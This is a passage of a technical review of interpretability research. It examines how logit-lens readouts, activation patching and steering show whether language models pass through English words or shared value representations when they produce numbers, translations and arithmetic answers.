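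Another drawback of option letters is that a letter such as "B" doesn't indicate the content of the answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions in four open models, ranking only the four option letters at each layer. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improved most. On all four sets of questions, this was layer 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. On three of the sets, it was layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B, and on the fourth it was layer 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen's accuracy when only the four letters were ranked rose from 26% before that layer to 87% after it.

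They conclude that the model commits to its answer at this layer. Some layer must always show the largest improvement, so the evidence is the size of the jump and its recurrence at the same layer on at least three of the four sets in every model. But the jump could also mark the point where the model converts an answer it chose earlier into a letter. They acknowledge in their limitations section that middle layers may favour forms such as "b", "second" or "B)", which the analysis leaves out. If "second" led at layer 22 and "B" at layer 25, this would be a handover, but the restricted readout would show a sudden decision at layer 25. Rana cites work by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) that is consistent with this, in which models choose an option by its content before linking it to a letter.

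Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal relabelled the options of the same science questions with Arabic or Roman numerals. Accuracy still jumped at the same layer, but the size of the jump changed. For Qwen, accuracy after layer 25 was 70% with letters and 73% with Arabic numerals, both within two points of the final figure. With Roman numerals it was 57%, twenty points below the final 77%. Since the questions and options were identical, the label format affects how sudden the decision looks. Either Qwen decides later when the labels are Roman, or it decides at the same depth but needs more layers to produce the label. Pooling several forms of each option could help distinguish these explanations.

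A restricted readout can also make an answer appear to change when it hasn't. Venkatesh recorded which single-token integer from 1 to 19 ranked highest. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top integer at layers 11 to 13 went from 17 to 14, then to 4 and back to 17. But in the unrestricted readout, no number ranked first until layer 22. The earlier changes were among tokens that all ranked below some other token, so they probably provide little information about the answer.

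### A check that doesn't use output words

Every score so far relies on the unembedding. Rana instead measured the value by comparing hidden states with one another. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions. The questions had only 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports, so each answer recurred many times. For each answer at each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of the questions to which the model gave that answer, and called this average the answer centroid. Rana could then match each new question's state to the nearest centroid, using centroids built from questions about other people, places or films.

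In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid matched the model's eventual answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and the match rate later peaked at 94%. Rana then removed from every state the components along the unembedding rows of all the tokens in the 62 names. The match rate near the end of the network was still 94%, so the method doesn't depend on the directions that the logit lens uses.

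The centroids also have some connection to the model's output. For questions the model had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the hidden state by the difference between the right answer's centroid and the wrong one's. When applied 90% of the way through the network, this shift produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same length.

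When the top token moves from "eight" to "8" in a detour, the method would check which centroid is nearest the hidden state. If it is still the centroid for eight, only the form has changed. If the nearest centroid has changed too, the answer probably has as well. Centroids become informative early enough for this, at least in Llama models with 32 layers. They become informative at around layer 15, and the English words in the Chinese experiment led from layer 17.

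However, no one in these studies has tried it on numbers, and the jump in match rate was much smaller for sports, the only answers in Rana's set that aren't names. Rana also notes that a centroid may encode a plan to say a certain word. If so, questions answered "8" and questions answered "eight" could have different centroids, and a change of form would look like a change of answer. Comparing centroids built separately from the two groups would show whether they differ.

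### When the answer itself changes

Models that miscount contrast most clearly with a detour, because their final answer is wrong in any notation. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked 12 open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". They used 10,000 prompts, with the correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

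Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information seems to be lost on the way. Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and tracked the gap

Δp = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

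The final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper concludes that late layers suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed. The Qwen2.5-3B figure doesn't match the paper's breakdown, which attributes 9 points to the final layer's attention heads and 8 to its feed-forward block.

The gap can widen without the model suppressing the correct answer. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.10 and the correct "2" has 0.05, with the rest on tokens that aren't digits. If the last layer multiplies every digit's probability by six, the two end at 0.60 and 0.30. The gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30, although the correct digit has gained probability and "1" is still twice as likely. Late layers tend to select the form of the output, so some of the widening probably comes from this shift toward digits. Choosing only prompts with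 wrong answers also guarantees a positive final gap.

The difference between the logits of two digits avoids this problem, because a boost to all digits cancels out. Datta and colleagues used this measure in their patching experiments. Patching activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt should normally favour the original answer, but patching one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced the preference for that answer by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This is better evidence of suppression than the probability gap, though it concerns a single head. The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

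Even so, the averages do not establish that the correct digit ever ranked first. In practice, the readout compared only the digits 1, 2 and 3, so it also can't show whether "two" ranked first in the middle layers before "1" overtook it. Pooling the digit with the word would test whether the right value ranked first and then fell behind.

Venkatesh traces single prompts layer by layer. Five instruction-tuned models had to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. In the models that answered incorrectly, the readout settled on the wrong answer between 85% and 93% of the way through the network.

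In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 before the feed-forward block of layer 14 and 8 after it. The correct 10 stayed among the top five tokens but never led, so one wrong value replaced another. Llama-3.2-3B matched the invented digits-only example more closely. Its leading number was 14 at layers 22 and 23, 10 at layers 24 and 25, and 14 again from layer 26, so the answer's value changed and then returned. If "fourteen" had led at layers 24 and 25 instead of "10", the top token would have changed just as often, but the model's answer would have stayed the same.

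Venkatesh tested the role of these blocks by removing or replacing their outputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the output of layer 14's feed-forward block to zero left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 or 15, so the count was never correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, the equivalent block is in layer 26. When Venkatesh replaced its output with an average from lists of different words, the model counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 correctly but gave 11 for a list of ten. The block clearly contributes to the error, but the results don't support the simple explanation that the correct answer would reach the output if one component stopped overwriting it.

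The evidence that the model represented the count throughout its layers is also weaker than it looks. Probes predicted the number of repetitions with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. But each repetition adds one token to the prompt, so the count increases with the position of the last token, and the probes may have recovered the prompt's length instead. The test also used only 13 such prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions.

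Before these counting studies, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had seen late changes of answer in *Overthinking the Truth*, where they gave models prompts with misleading examples. Curth and colleagues summarise the result as accuracy peaking at intermediate layers and then declining. The two counting papers extend the idea to prompts without such examples, though their evidence that a correct answer came first is less direct.

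A token that isn't an answer can also outrank the correct answer. Curth and colleagues found that in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, the correct relation ranked first for up to 50% of the longest family stories in intermediate layers, but for only 10% at the output. The final top token was often "\_\_\_", a blank to fill in. They suspect the prompt format was the cause, since the model's later training used a chat template that they left out. Because a blank is neither another form of "grandson" nor another relation, they also recorded which of the 14 relation words ranked highest, regardless of other tokens. If the correct relation still ranks first among the 14, the model's choice of relation hasn't changed, even though it would output something else.

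### Unsteady trajectories as a sign of uncertainty

If a token's rank rises and falls from layer to layer, one might take this as a sign that the model is unsure. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, turns the idea into a score. For each word in a text, Rathi followed the logit lens rank of the token that actually came next and computed

U = 1 − (αM + βE + γP)

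M, for monotonicity, is the fraction of steps from one layer to the next at which the token's rank improved. E, for entry speed, is higher the earlier the token entered the top 100. P, for persistence, is the fraction of layers in which the token ranked in the top ten. The weights α, β and γ come from fitting the score to correct and incorrect predictions, and persistence received most of the weight, 0.861.

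Rathi evaluated the score on 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, children's stories and social media posts, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability. For predictions with a final probability between 0.4 and 0.6, where an extra signal would be most useful, the trajectory score did worse than the final probability, at 0.601 compared with 0.837.

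The design may explain part of the overall advantage. As described, the score tracks the rank of the actual next token, which is unknown when a model is generating new text. A token that spends many layers in the top ten, including the last ones, is also more likely to be the final prediction. In practice, the score would have to track the model's own predicted token, and the result could differ.

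The score also gives no credit to other forms of the answer, so it can count a detour as hesitation. The vocabulary in the invented examples has only six tokens, so we use first place instead of the top ten. In the detour, "8" is in first place at two of the four layers, which gives a persistence of 0.5. Where the answer really changed, "8" is in first place at three of the four, which gives 0.75. The steady answer therefore looks less certain than the one that changed. With pooled values, persistence rises to 1 for the detour and stays at 0.75 for the real change.

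Monotonicity (M) fails in a different way. The rank of "8" is 1, 2, 3, 1 in the detour and 1, 2, 1, 1 in the other case. Each sequence improves once in three steps, so M is 1/3 for both. Pooling doesn't fix this part of the formula, because a value that always ranks first can't improve and therefore scores zero.

The actual score uses the top ten, so it penalizes a change of form less than this small example suggests. If "eight" pushes "8" from first to second place, persistence doesn't change. The penalty is large when the final form ranks low for many layers, as a Chinese word may while its English translation leads. Rathi's category of "Late Rise" tokens, which gain rank sharply only in the last quarter of the network, would include such cases. In the project's data, 86.1% of these tokens were wrong predictions, but the texts were ordinary English, where few answers have to change language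 or notation. We therefore can't infer from this figure how reliable a late rise is when a model translates or does arithmetic.

When judging the final prediction, Rathi accepted synonyms listed in the dictionary database WordNet. Accepting them at the intermediate layers too would reduce the penalty for a change of form. But WordNet wouldn't cover Chinese characters, alternative spacing or most differences between digits and words, so the lists of accepted forms would need the same care as those for pooled probability.

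### How often returns occur

None of the studies described so far counts returns between surface forms across prompts and models, so they don't estimate how common these returns are. Kongmanee's gap comes closest, but it mixes changes of form with changes of answer. Venkatesh's return from 14 to 10 and back is a change of value on one prompt. Most other results are averages, which can hide returns on individual prompts.

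A count of returns would have to deal with near ties. Suppose that "8" and "eight" are level for five layers, that the leader at each one is random and independent of the others, and that "8" leads from then on. A return appears whenever "8" leads at one of the five layers and "eight" leads at a later one. Of the 32 possible sequences, the only six that avoid this are those in which "eight" leads for the first zero to five layers and "8" leads for the rest. The other 26, or 81%, would count as returns although neither form was really ahead in those layers. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the lead would change less often in practice, but the risk of false returns is large enough to matter in a model such as Llama-3, where the average scores of numeral and word stay level for many layers.

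Requiring a minimum lead, for example one logit, would remove most of these false returns. The count should also leave out layers where the pooled probability is low. Reporting the rate at several minimum leads, separately for each prompt type and model, would show how much of the result depends on the cut-off.

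## Whether the model uses the alternative form

Even if careful measurement shows the alternative form in the readout at intermediate layers, the model may not need it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The translation explanation is that the model works out its answer as an English word and then converts it into the required form. The shared-value explanation is that the model represents the number itself in a format that belongs to no notation but is closest to the tokens of the model's dominant form. The by-product explanation is that later layers don't use whatever makes the readout show "eight" and take the answer from elsewhere in the hidden state.

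Suppose the model is about to write "8" while "eight" leads in the readout. The explanations predict different outputs after two changes to the part of the hidden state that the readout reflects:

| Change to the hidden state | Translation | Shared value | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the value eight with seven | "7" | "7" | "8" |
| Remove what is specific to the English word, keep the value | Wrong answer | "8" | "8" |

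Most published interventions change the value, which can rule out the by-product explanation but can't separate translation from a shared value, because that requires removing the word. Many of these interventions also replace or shift the whole hidden state, so when one succeeds, it is unclear which part of the state was responsible.

### Concepts that lie near English

Wendler and colleagues argue that their Llama-2 readouts, in which "flower" appears before 花, reflect a shared value, although they look like translation. They start by noting that the logit lens can miss part of the hidden state. Logits are dot products with the unembedding rows, so any component orthogonal to all the rows would have no effect on them. No direction in Llama-2 is orthogonal to every row, but the rows are spread unevenly, with a quarter of their principal components accounting for half of their variance. Much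 of a hidden state can therefore lie in directions that hardly affect any token's score.

To measure how much of the state does affect the scores, they defined a quantity called token energy:

E(h)² = mean_t cos²(h, u_t) / mean_(s,t) cos²(u_s, u_t)

Here h is the hidden state, and u_s and u_t are the unembedding rows of tokens s and t. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and every token, and the denominator is the same average between pairs of tokens. A state that pointed in the same direction as a randomly chosen token would have an E² of 1 on average. When the 80-layer Llama-2 translated into Chinese, E stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as the readout switched from English to Chinese.

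Wendler and colleagues conclude that from layer 41 to layer 70 the model operates in a "concept space". The state encodes the meaning of the next word along with other information, such as the context and the target language. English tokens score highest because training on so much English text has made their rows respond most strongly to the concept. In the last ten layers, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards what it no longer needs. On this view, English is a semantic pivot but not a lexical one.

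The token energy gives this argument only modest support. Even at the output, where the state has to determine one Chinese token, E is 30%, so 20% in the middle layers isn't low by comparison. The measure also averages over the whole vocabulary, so it can't show whether the part of the state near the tokens encodes an English word or a neutral concept, or which part the later layers use.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

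Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea with activation patching on the 32-layer Llama-2. They paired translation prompts that differed in source language, target language and concept. For example, the first prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

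After a patch at any layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. A patch at any layer from 12 to 16 made it write "limone", Italian for "lemon", so the patch changed the language but not the concept. A patch at a later layer made it write "libro", Italian for "book". The choice of output language therefore reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

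To change the concept without changing the language, they patched a different position, replacing the states at the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer upwards, with states from the German word for "book". The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book", provided the patch began no later than layer 15. A patch that begins later fails because the last position has already received the relevant information from the original word.

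These results show that a single patch can change either the concept or the language, but a model that translated word by word could behave in the same way. It could read the German word from the patched states and apply a German-to-Chinese conversion. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. If the state for "book" in language i is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over k languages is

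(1/k) Σ_i (z_book + z_i) = z_book + (1/k) Σ_i z_i

If the states encode the concept separately from the language, averaging them leaves the concept part unchanged and blends only the language parts. But if each state encodes a particular word, such as the German "Buch" or the Spanish "libro", the average mixes different words. No conversion from a single language can handle that mixture, so the probability of the right Chinese word should fall.

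Performance improved when the states were averaged over five prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair produced no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

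The experiment is good evidence against a direct conversion from the input language, but it doesn't exclude a pivot through English. If the model had already turned each of the five words into the English "book" at that position, averaging would preserve the English word just as well as a language-neutral concept. One of the five states also came from the Chinese word, which was the correct answer, so part of the improvement could have come from copying it.

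In a further experiment that avoids the copying problem, Dumas and colleagues averaged states from Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish words for a concept and had the model define it in French. A program that scores similarity of meaning rated these definitions about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones the model wrote when given the word normally. An English intermediate could still explain this result. The concepts were also simple and mostly easy to picture, and Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", which have no simple equivalent in other languages.

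### Steering with English words

Another intervention takes a direction from English text and adds it to the model's hidden states while the model processes other input. Wu and colleagues ran Llama-3 on the words "Good" and "Bad", took the difference between the hidden states at a middle layer, and added a multiple of it near the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. On 1,000 openings in each language, the English direction changed the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as a direction from words in the text's own language. Fluency and relevance usually didn't drop significantly.

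Wu and colleagues used the same approach for arithmetic. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write "3". They took hidden states from English phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word should be "three", and computed the direction from "three" to "two". They then added this direction at the plus sign. They counted a success only if the model wrote the digit "2" and then "+1", giving the correct equation 4=1+2+1. Over 846 additions, the success rate exceeded 90% at the best strength.

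The English origin of the direction makes this look like evidence for translation, but the subtraction removes most of what is English about it. Suppose the state before "three" is v₃ + e and the state before "two" is v₂ + e, where e is whatever the two English contexts share. Then

(v₂ + e) − (v₃ + e) = v₂ − v₃

Only the value changes. So if values and forms combine additively, a direction from English words can steer digits even if the model never uses English number words. The same applies to "Good" and "Bad". Both experiments favour a shared value over the by-product explanation, but they can't distinguish a shared value from translation.

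The steering took place at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2. With so few layers left, the added direction may have raised the score of "2" almost directly. After writing "4=1+2", any model that can do the sum should add 1, whatever caused it to write the "2". The "+1" is therefore better evidence that the steering left the model's arithmetic intact than that the change reached the model's reasoning, as Wu and colleagues interpret it.

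In some other interventions, Wu and colleagues used the unembedding rows of English words directly. In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) mean the same thing. For 159 single-argument calls, they added the difference between the rows for "start" and "end" at layer 17 of Llama-2, just after the opening bracket. Up to 67% of the calls changed to the two-argument form. In Chameleon, a model that processes images and text, they replaced the hidden states for a patch of colour with the difference between the rows for two colour words. At the best layer, the model then gave the new colour for that patch and the correct colour for the rest of the image in more than 80% of cases.

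These experiments are harder to reconcile with the by-product explanation, because the later layers responded to the same directions that the logit lens reads. They show that adding English-word directions can change the output, but a model can respond to an artificially added direction without normally depending on it. The translation explanation requires the model to depend on these directions.

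### Why English directions may work better

Schut and colleagues tried to make four models produce a sentence containing a target word. They built steering directions for 72 words from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used a second direction to set the output language. An attempt failed if the word didn't appear or the text became incoherent. The English directions generally worked best, even better than those from the output language.

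Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal concept space, directions from every language should work equally well, but this is only true if the directions are equally accurate. All four models saw a lot of English in training, so their hidden states for English sentences may encode the same concept with less noise. In the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues, a mean over several languages worked better than a single language, which suggests that such noise matters. A useful test would compare the English directions with an average over the other four languages. If the average worked as well as English, the English advantage would probably come from precision. If the English directions still worked better, the concept space would seem to contain something specifically English.

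Other results in the same study point towards a shared value with some language mixed in. Directions for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, and part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences. Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for a question about a capital city in two languages:

α · h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) · h(capital of Canada)

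As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy generally moved smoothly between the accuracies for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed, as one would expect if the two states had a common value part and separate language parts. The models tended to answer in English. However, many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in several languages, so this task varies the form of the answer less than ordinary vocabulary would.

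Schut and colleagues suggest that their results may disagree with those of Dumas and colleagues because the tasks differ. Translating one word concentrates the probability on a single right answer, while writing an open-ended sentence leaves many choices. A model might also encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes. On balance, the steering result from Schut and colleagues favours a concept space that leans towards English, but it doesn't show that the model has to pass through English words.

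### Switching the script

Researchers have come closer to changing only the form by varying the script. *The Latin Substrate* used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, written in both native script and Latin letters, and calculated the difference between the two versions' average hidden states at each layer. Because the sentences had the same content, this difference should mostly reflect the script.

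Adding the direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B usually made the model switch scripts while largely keeping the content. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to improve time management, it gave its advice in romanised Hindi. The direction also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters, although those languages were not used to construct it. Pushing languages that use Latin letters away from them produced a variety of scripts, such as Cyrillic for Polish.

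The authors then searched for the attention heads that control the choice of script. They copied each head's output from a native-script prompt into the matching romanised prompt and measured how far the next token's probability moved towards native script. The five heads with the largest effect were all between layers 20 and 30 of 32. Patching these five together switched the output from Latin letters to Devanagari on 36% of 70 test prompts when the patch covered only the first token, and on all of them when it covered every token. Patching five random heads or only the top three had no effect. Patching the same five heads was less effective at switching from Devanagari to Latin letters, changing 4% of outputs when it covered only the first token and 77% when it covered every token.

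When the authors switched off the top ten heads on native-script prompts, 20% of the answers came out in Latin script, which the authors take as a sign that Latin script is the model's default. The other 80% stayed in native script, so the model must have other ways to select it.

A small set of late components can change an answer's spelling without changing its content, which fits the shared-value explanation well. However, the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the romanised pieces that appear in the middle layers. Those pieces came from transliteration prompts, whereas the interventions used ordinary questions and changed the script of the final answer. To test whether the model uses the pieces, one would remove the Latin-script direction while the model converts a word into Devanagari, and check whether the spelling is still right.

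### One mechanism for sums, months and weekdays

The best evidence on numbers comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For offsets within one cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

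The model adds ordinary numbers rather than stepping around a circle of twelve months, even though its hidden states for month names form a circle. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, and the feed-forward block of layer 18 adds six at the last position to get 14. Later layers convert 14 to February.

To find this step, the researchers used distributed alignment search. The method trains a matrix R whose columns span a few directions in the hidden state, so that copying only those directions from another prompt changes the answer in a predicted way:

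h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the state from the original prompt and h_c is the state from the other prompt. The rest of h_o stays the same. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month or the offset with more than 95% success. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result instead. Plain sums showed the same pattern at the same layer.

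They then copied the result from one task into the other. A patch from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. A patch from "six months after August" into a sum made it write 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with the extra hundred as correct, patches from month questions into sums worked in over 60% of cases. Patches from "three" and "fifteen" gave different numbers even though both correspond to March, so the state after the addition still held the full sum.

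These patches transferred the value but not its surface form. The sum's digits never appeared as the answer to a month or weekday question, and a patch from a month question never made a month name more likely in a sum. The month questions used words for their offsets and the sums used digits, yet both led to the same internal representation. This is stronger evidence for a shared value than any of the language experiments, because the researchers changed a few chosen directions instead of the whole state. However, 14 is an intermediate result, not a surface form of "February", so a readout that went from "14" to "February" would show a change of value.

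The state encodes a sum n as positions on several circles, which doesn't look like a written number in any notation. The circles have periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and n lies at an angle of 2πn/T on each. They are much like the circles Levy and Geva found for the digits of input numbers.

Odd and even numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle for T = 2, and 14 and 24 coincide on the circle for T = 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model solves a small addition on each circle in parallel. For example, 6 + 8 gives 0 on the T = 2 circle and 4 on the T = 5 and T = 10 circles. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block, perform most of the computation the researchers identified, and the same neurons are active in all four tasks. Both digits and English number words count in tens, so the base-10 pattern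 isn't evidence for one notation over the other.

Feucht and colleagues also located the circles using sums alone, then used them to steer the model's answers to date questions. The question "What is four months after March?" has the sum 7, so moving the state to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such interventions shifted the output towards the intended month, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the later computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

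A narrow form of the translation explanation is still possible. The directions copied between tasks might include a component specific to the English word "fourteen", since the researchers didn't compare number words with numerals in that part of the state. But the results can be explained without one.

### Circuits for numerals and number words

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the two notations directly. They looked for the circuit for each of ten tasks in five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. A circuit is a subset of the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks sufficient to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

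Two of the tasks used the same calculation in different notations. In one, the model completed "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" with "5". In the other, it read "two times one plus three" and answered "five". In a third task, the model had to convert the expression from digits to words without calculating the result, and in a fourth it had to do the reverse conversion. The remaining tasks included grammatical agreement, identifying the head word of a phrase, and word problems.

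To find a circuit, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers. For each connection, they estimated how much the answer would change if that connection carried its signal from the other prompt. They kept the highest-scoring connections, such as the top 2.5%. They then compared circuits by the share of connections the circuits had in common and by how well one task's circuit could perform another task. In the second test, every connection outside the circuit being tested carried its signal from the other prompt.

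The circuits depended more on the required ability than on the vocabulary. Calculating in numerals and in number words used similar circuits, but merely spelling out the same expression used different ones. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from linguistic ones, including those for parsing sentences structured like the expressions.

The circuits for the two notations could be similar because the notations share a representation of value, or because the model converts digits into English words and does all its arithmetic in words. The spelling-out task helps to separate these explanations. If the model translated digits into words and back during a calculation, it should use some of the same connections as when it spells out a number on request. The arithmetic and spelling-out circuits differ, which counts against translation.

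This evidence isn't decisive, partly because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token in the main experiments. In the spelling-out task, that token is a number copied from the prompt, such as "two", whereas in a calculation the model would have to translate a number it has just worked out. The two conversions could happen in different places. The circuits are also coarse. Each feed-forward block counts as a single unit, so two circuits could both include the block at layer 18 but use different neurons in it. Feucht and colleagues found that the same neurons serve both sums and dates, which makes this less of a worry for Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't compare answers in digits with answers in words.

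### The missing experiment on digits and number words

None of these papers removes the part of the hidden state specific to a number word while keeping the value, which is the change that would distinguish translation from a shared value. Feucht and colleagues changed the value and kept the form. *The Latin Substrate* changed the form of the final answer, but only for scripts.

One way to set up the experiment is to split the unembedding row for each value v and form f into four parts:

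u(v, f) = μ + a_v + b_f + c_(v,f)

Here μ is the average row, a_v is what all the forms of a value share, and b_f is what all the tokens of a form share. The remainder, c_(v,f), is specific to one token. The translation explanation needs b_word, c_(8,word) or both, while the shared-value explanation needs only a_8. Removing b_word alone wouldn't be enough, because the state could still identify "eight" through c_(8,word).

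The natural test case is the set of prompts like "13=5+" on which Llama-3's scores for the digit and the word are about equal until layer 25. The experiment would remove the word-specific directions from the last position's state at every layer through layer 25, since later layers might restore them, and then let the model finish. These directions probably overlap with the value directions, so the experiment should remove only the part orthogonal to the value directions to preserve the value. If the removal works, the readout should show the scores for number words falling relative to those for digits, while the gap between "8" and "7" stays the same.

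If the model then made many more mistakes than after removing equally many random directions, the model would depend on the word. If it still wrote "8", translation would be unlikely, and the next test would be to replace a_8 with a_7. A change to "7" would favour a shared value, and an unchanged "8" would favour a by-product.

Directions from the unembedding may fit the middle layers poorly, so the experiment would be worth repeating with directions estimated from hidden states. These could come from pairs of prompts such as "13=5+" and "Thirteen equals five plus", which have the same answer in different forms. The second prompt would also allow the reverse test of removing what is specific to "8" when the model has to write "eight".

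## What a sequence of layer readouts says about reasoning

The tokens "eight" and "8" name the same number, whether or not a model uses the first to produce the second. A sequence of readouts can also contain different numbers. Some of these are probably steps of a calculation, but the readouts alone rarely establish that.

### Steps and restatements

The answer to "2 + 3 * 3 =" is 11. If a middle layer decodes to "9" and the last layer to "11", the 9 could be an intermediate step, since 3 * 3 = 9. If the middle layer decodes to "eleven", that is only the answer written as a word. The two cases look alike on a heatmap, with one token in the middle layers and another at the end.

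To count as a reasoning trace, a sequence of readouts should pass four tests:

1. Difference: the items have different values, not just different surface forms.
2. Need: the task requires the earlier items.
3. Order: each item appears after the items it depends on.
4. Change: replacing one item changes what follows in the way the task predicts. If we replace the 9 with a 12, the model should write "14".

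A detour of form, such as "eleven" appearing before "11", fails the difference test because both forms contribute to the same pooled probability. It also fails the need test, because the addition doesn't require an English word and the task doesn't require one form to come before the other. It can still pass the change test, since the model may well write "12" if we replace the value eleven with twelve while "eleven" leads the readout. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that "eleven" is a reasoning step rather than a restatement of the answer.

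If a model did solve the sum in English and then translate the result, the translation would be a stage in producing the output, but it would come after the calculation. Conversion is a step in the calculation only where the calculation depends on it, as when Llama-3.1-8B turns August into 8 to add six months.

The need test also has a weakness, because a task can be solved in several ways. A model can work out 2 * (3 + 4) as 2 * 7 or as 6 + 8, and the second method doesn't require the 7. We can use the test to choose which values to look for, but only an intervention can show that the model depends on them.

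The order in which values appear in the readouts can help distinguish a calculation from a shortcut. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that reason in hidden states instead of written text, using a task that requires repeated updates to a value. If the correct values emerge progressively, the model is probably carrying out the updates, but if it commits to an answer unusually early, it may be using a shortcut.

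A readout that follows only the final answer can't show intermediate steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tracked the rank of the correct answer across the layers of three reasoning models, on maths problems in 11 languages. Within each model, the curves were very similar across languages, and they conclude that the model forms its solution in largely the same way whatever the language. However, they ranked only the first token of each answer, and their models are based on Qwen2.5, which gives each digit its own token, so for an answer of 18 the curve follows only the "1". Similar curves may mean only that the model starts to favour a digit as its output at the same depth in every language.

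### Intermediate results in Llama 3.2-3B

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* is the main source for a count of intermediate results across many prompts. The paper tested Llama 3.2-3B on expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operations, one an addition or subtraction and the other a multiplication or division. Some expressions had parentheses, and every result was a positive whole number. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 prompts correctly, and the analysis covers only those 4,401.

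In 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts (64%), the intermediate result was the top token of the logit lens at some layer from 16 to 27. It always reached the top only after the layer's feed-forward block. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that a feed-forward block does the adding in Llama-3.1-8B.

The count pools digits and words, so it can't show which form led. The paper's description also fails to separate steps from restatements of the answer. For "2 + 3 * 3 =", it correctly gives 9 as the intermediate result, but the forms it lists ("11", "eleven" and "eleventh") are forms of the answer. This may be just a slip in the text, but a search that really worked this way would count restatements as steps.

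The paper gives no chance baseline. A random token would be too easy a comparison, because it would almost never match in a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, and the layers' readouts may favour small numbers in general. A fairer baseline would be the intermediate result of doing the wrong operation first, which is 5 for "2 + 3 * 3 =" and 9 for "(2 + 3) * 3 =". The paper's prompts include both kinds of expression, so it could have counted how often each number was the top readout when it was a correct intermediate result and when it wasn't.

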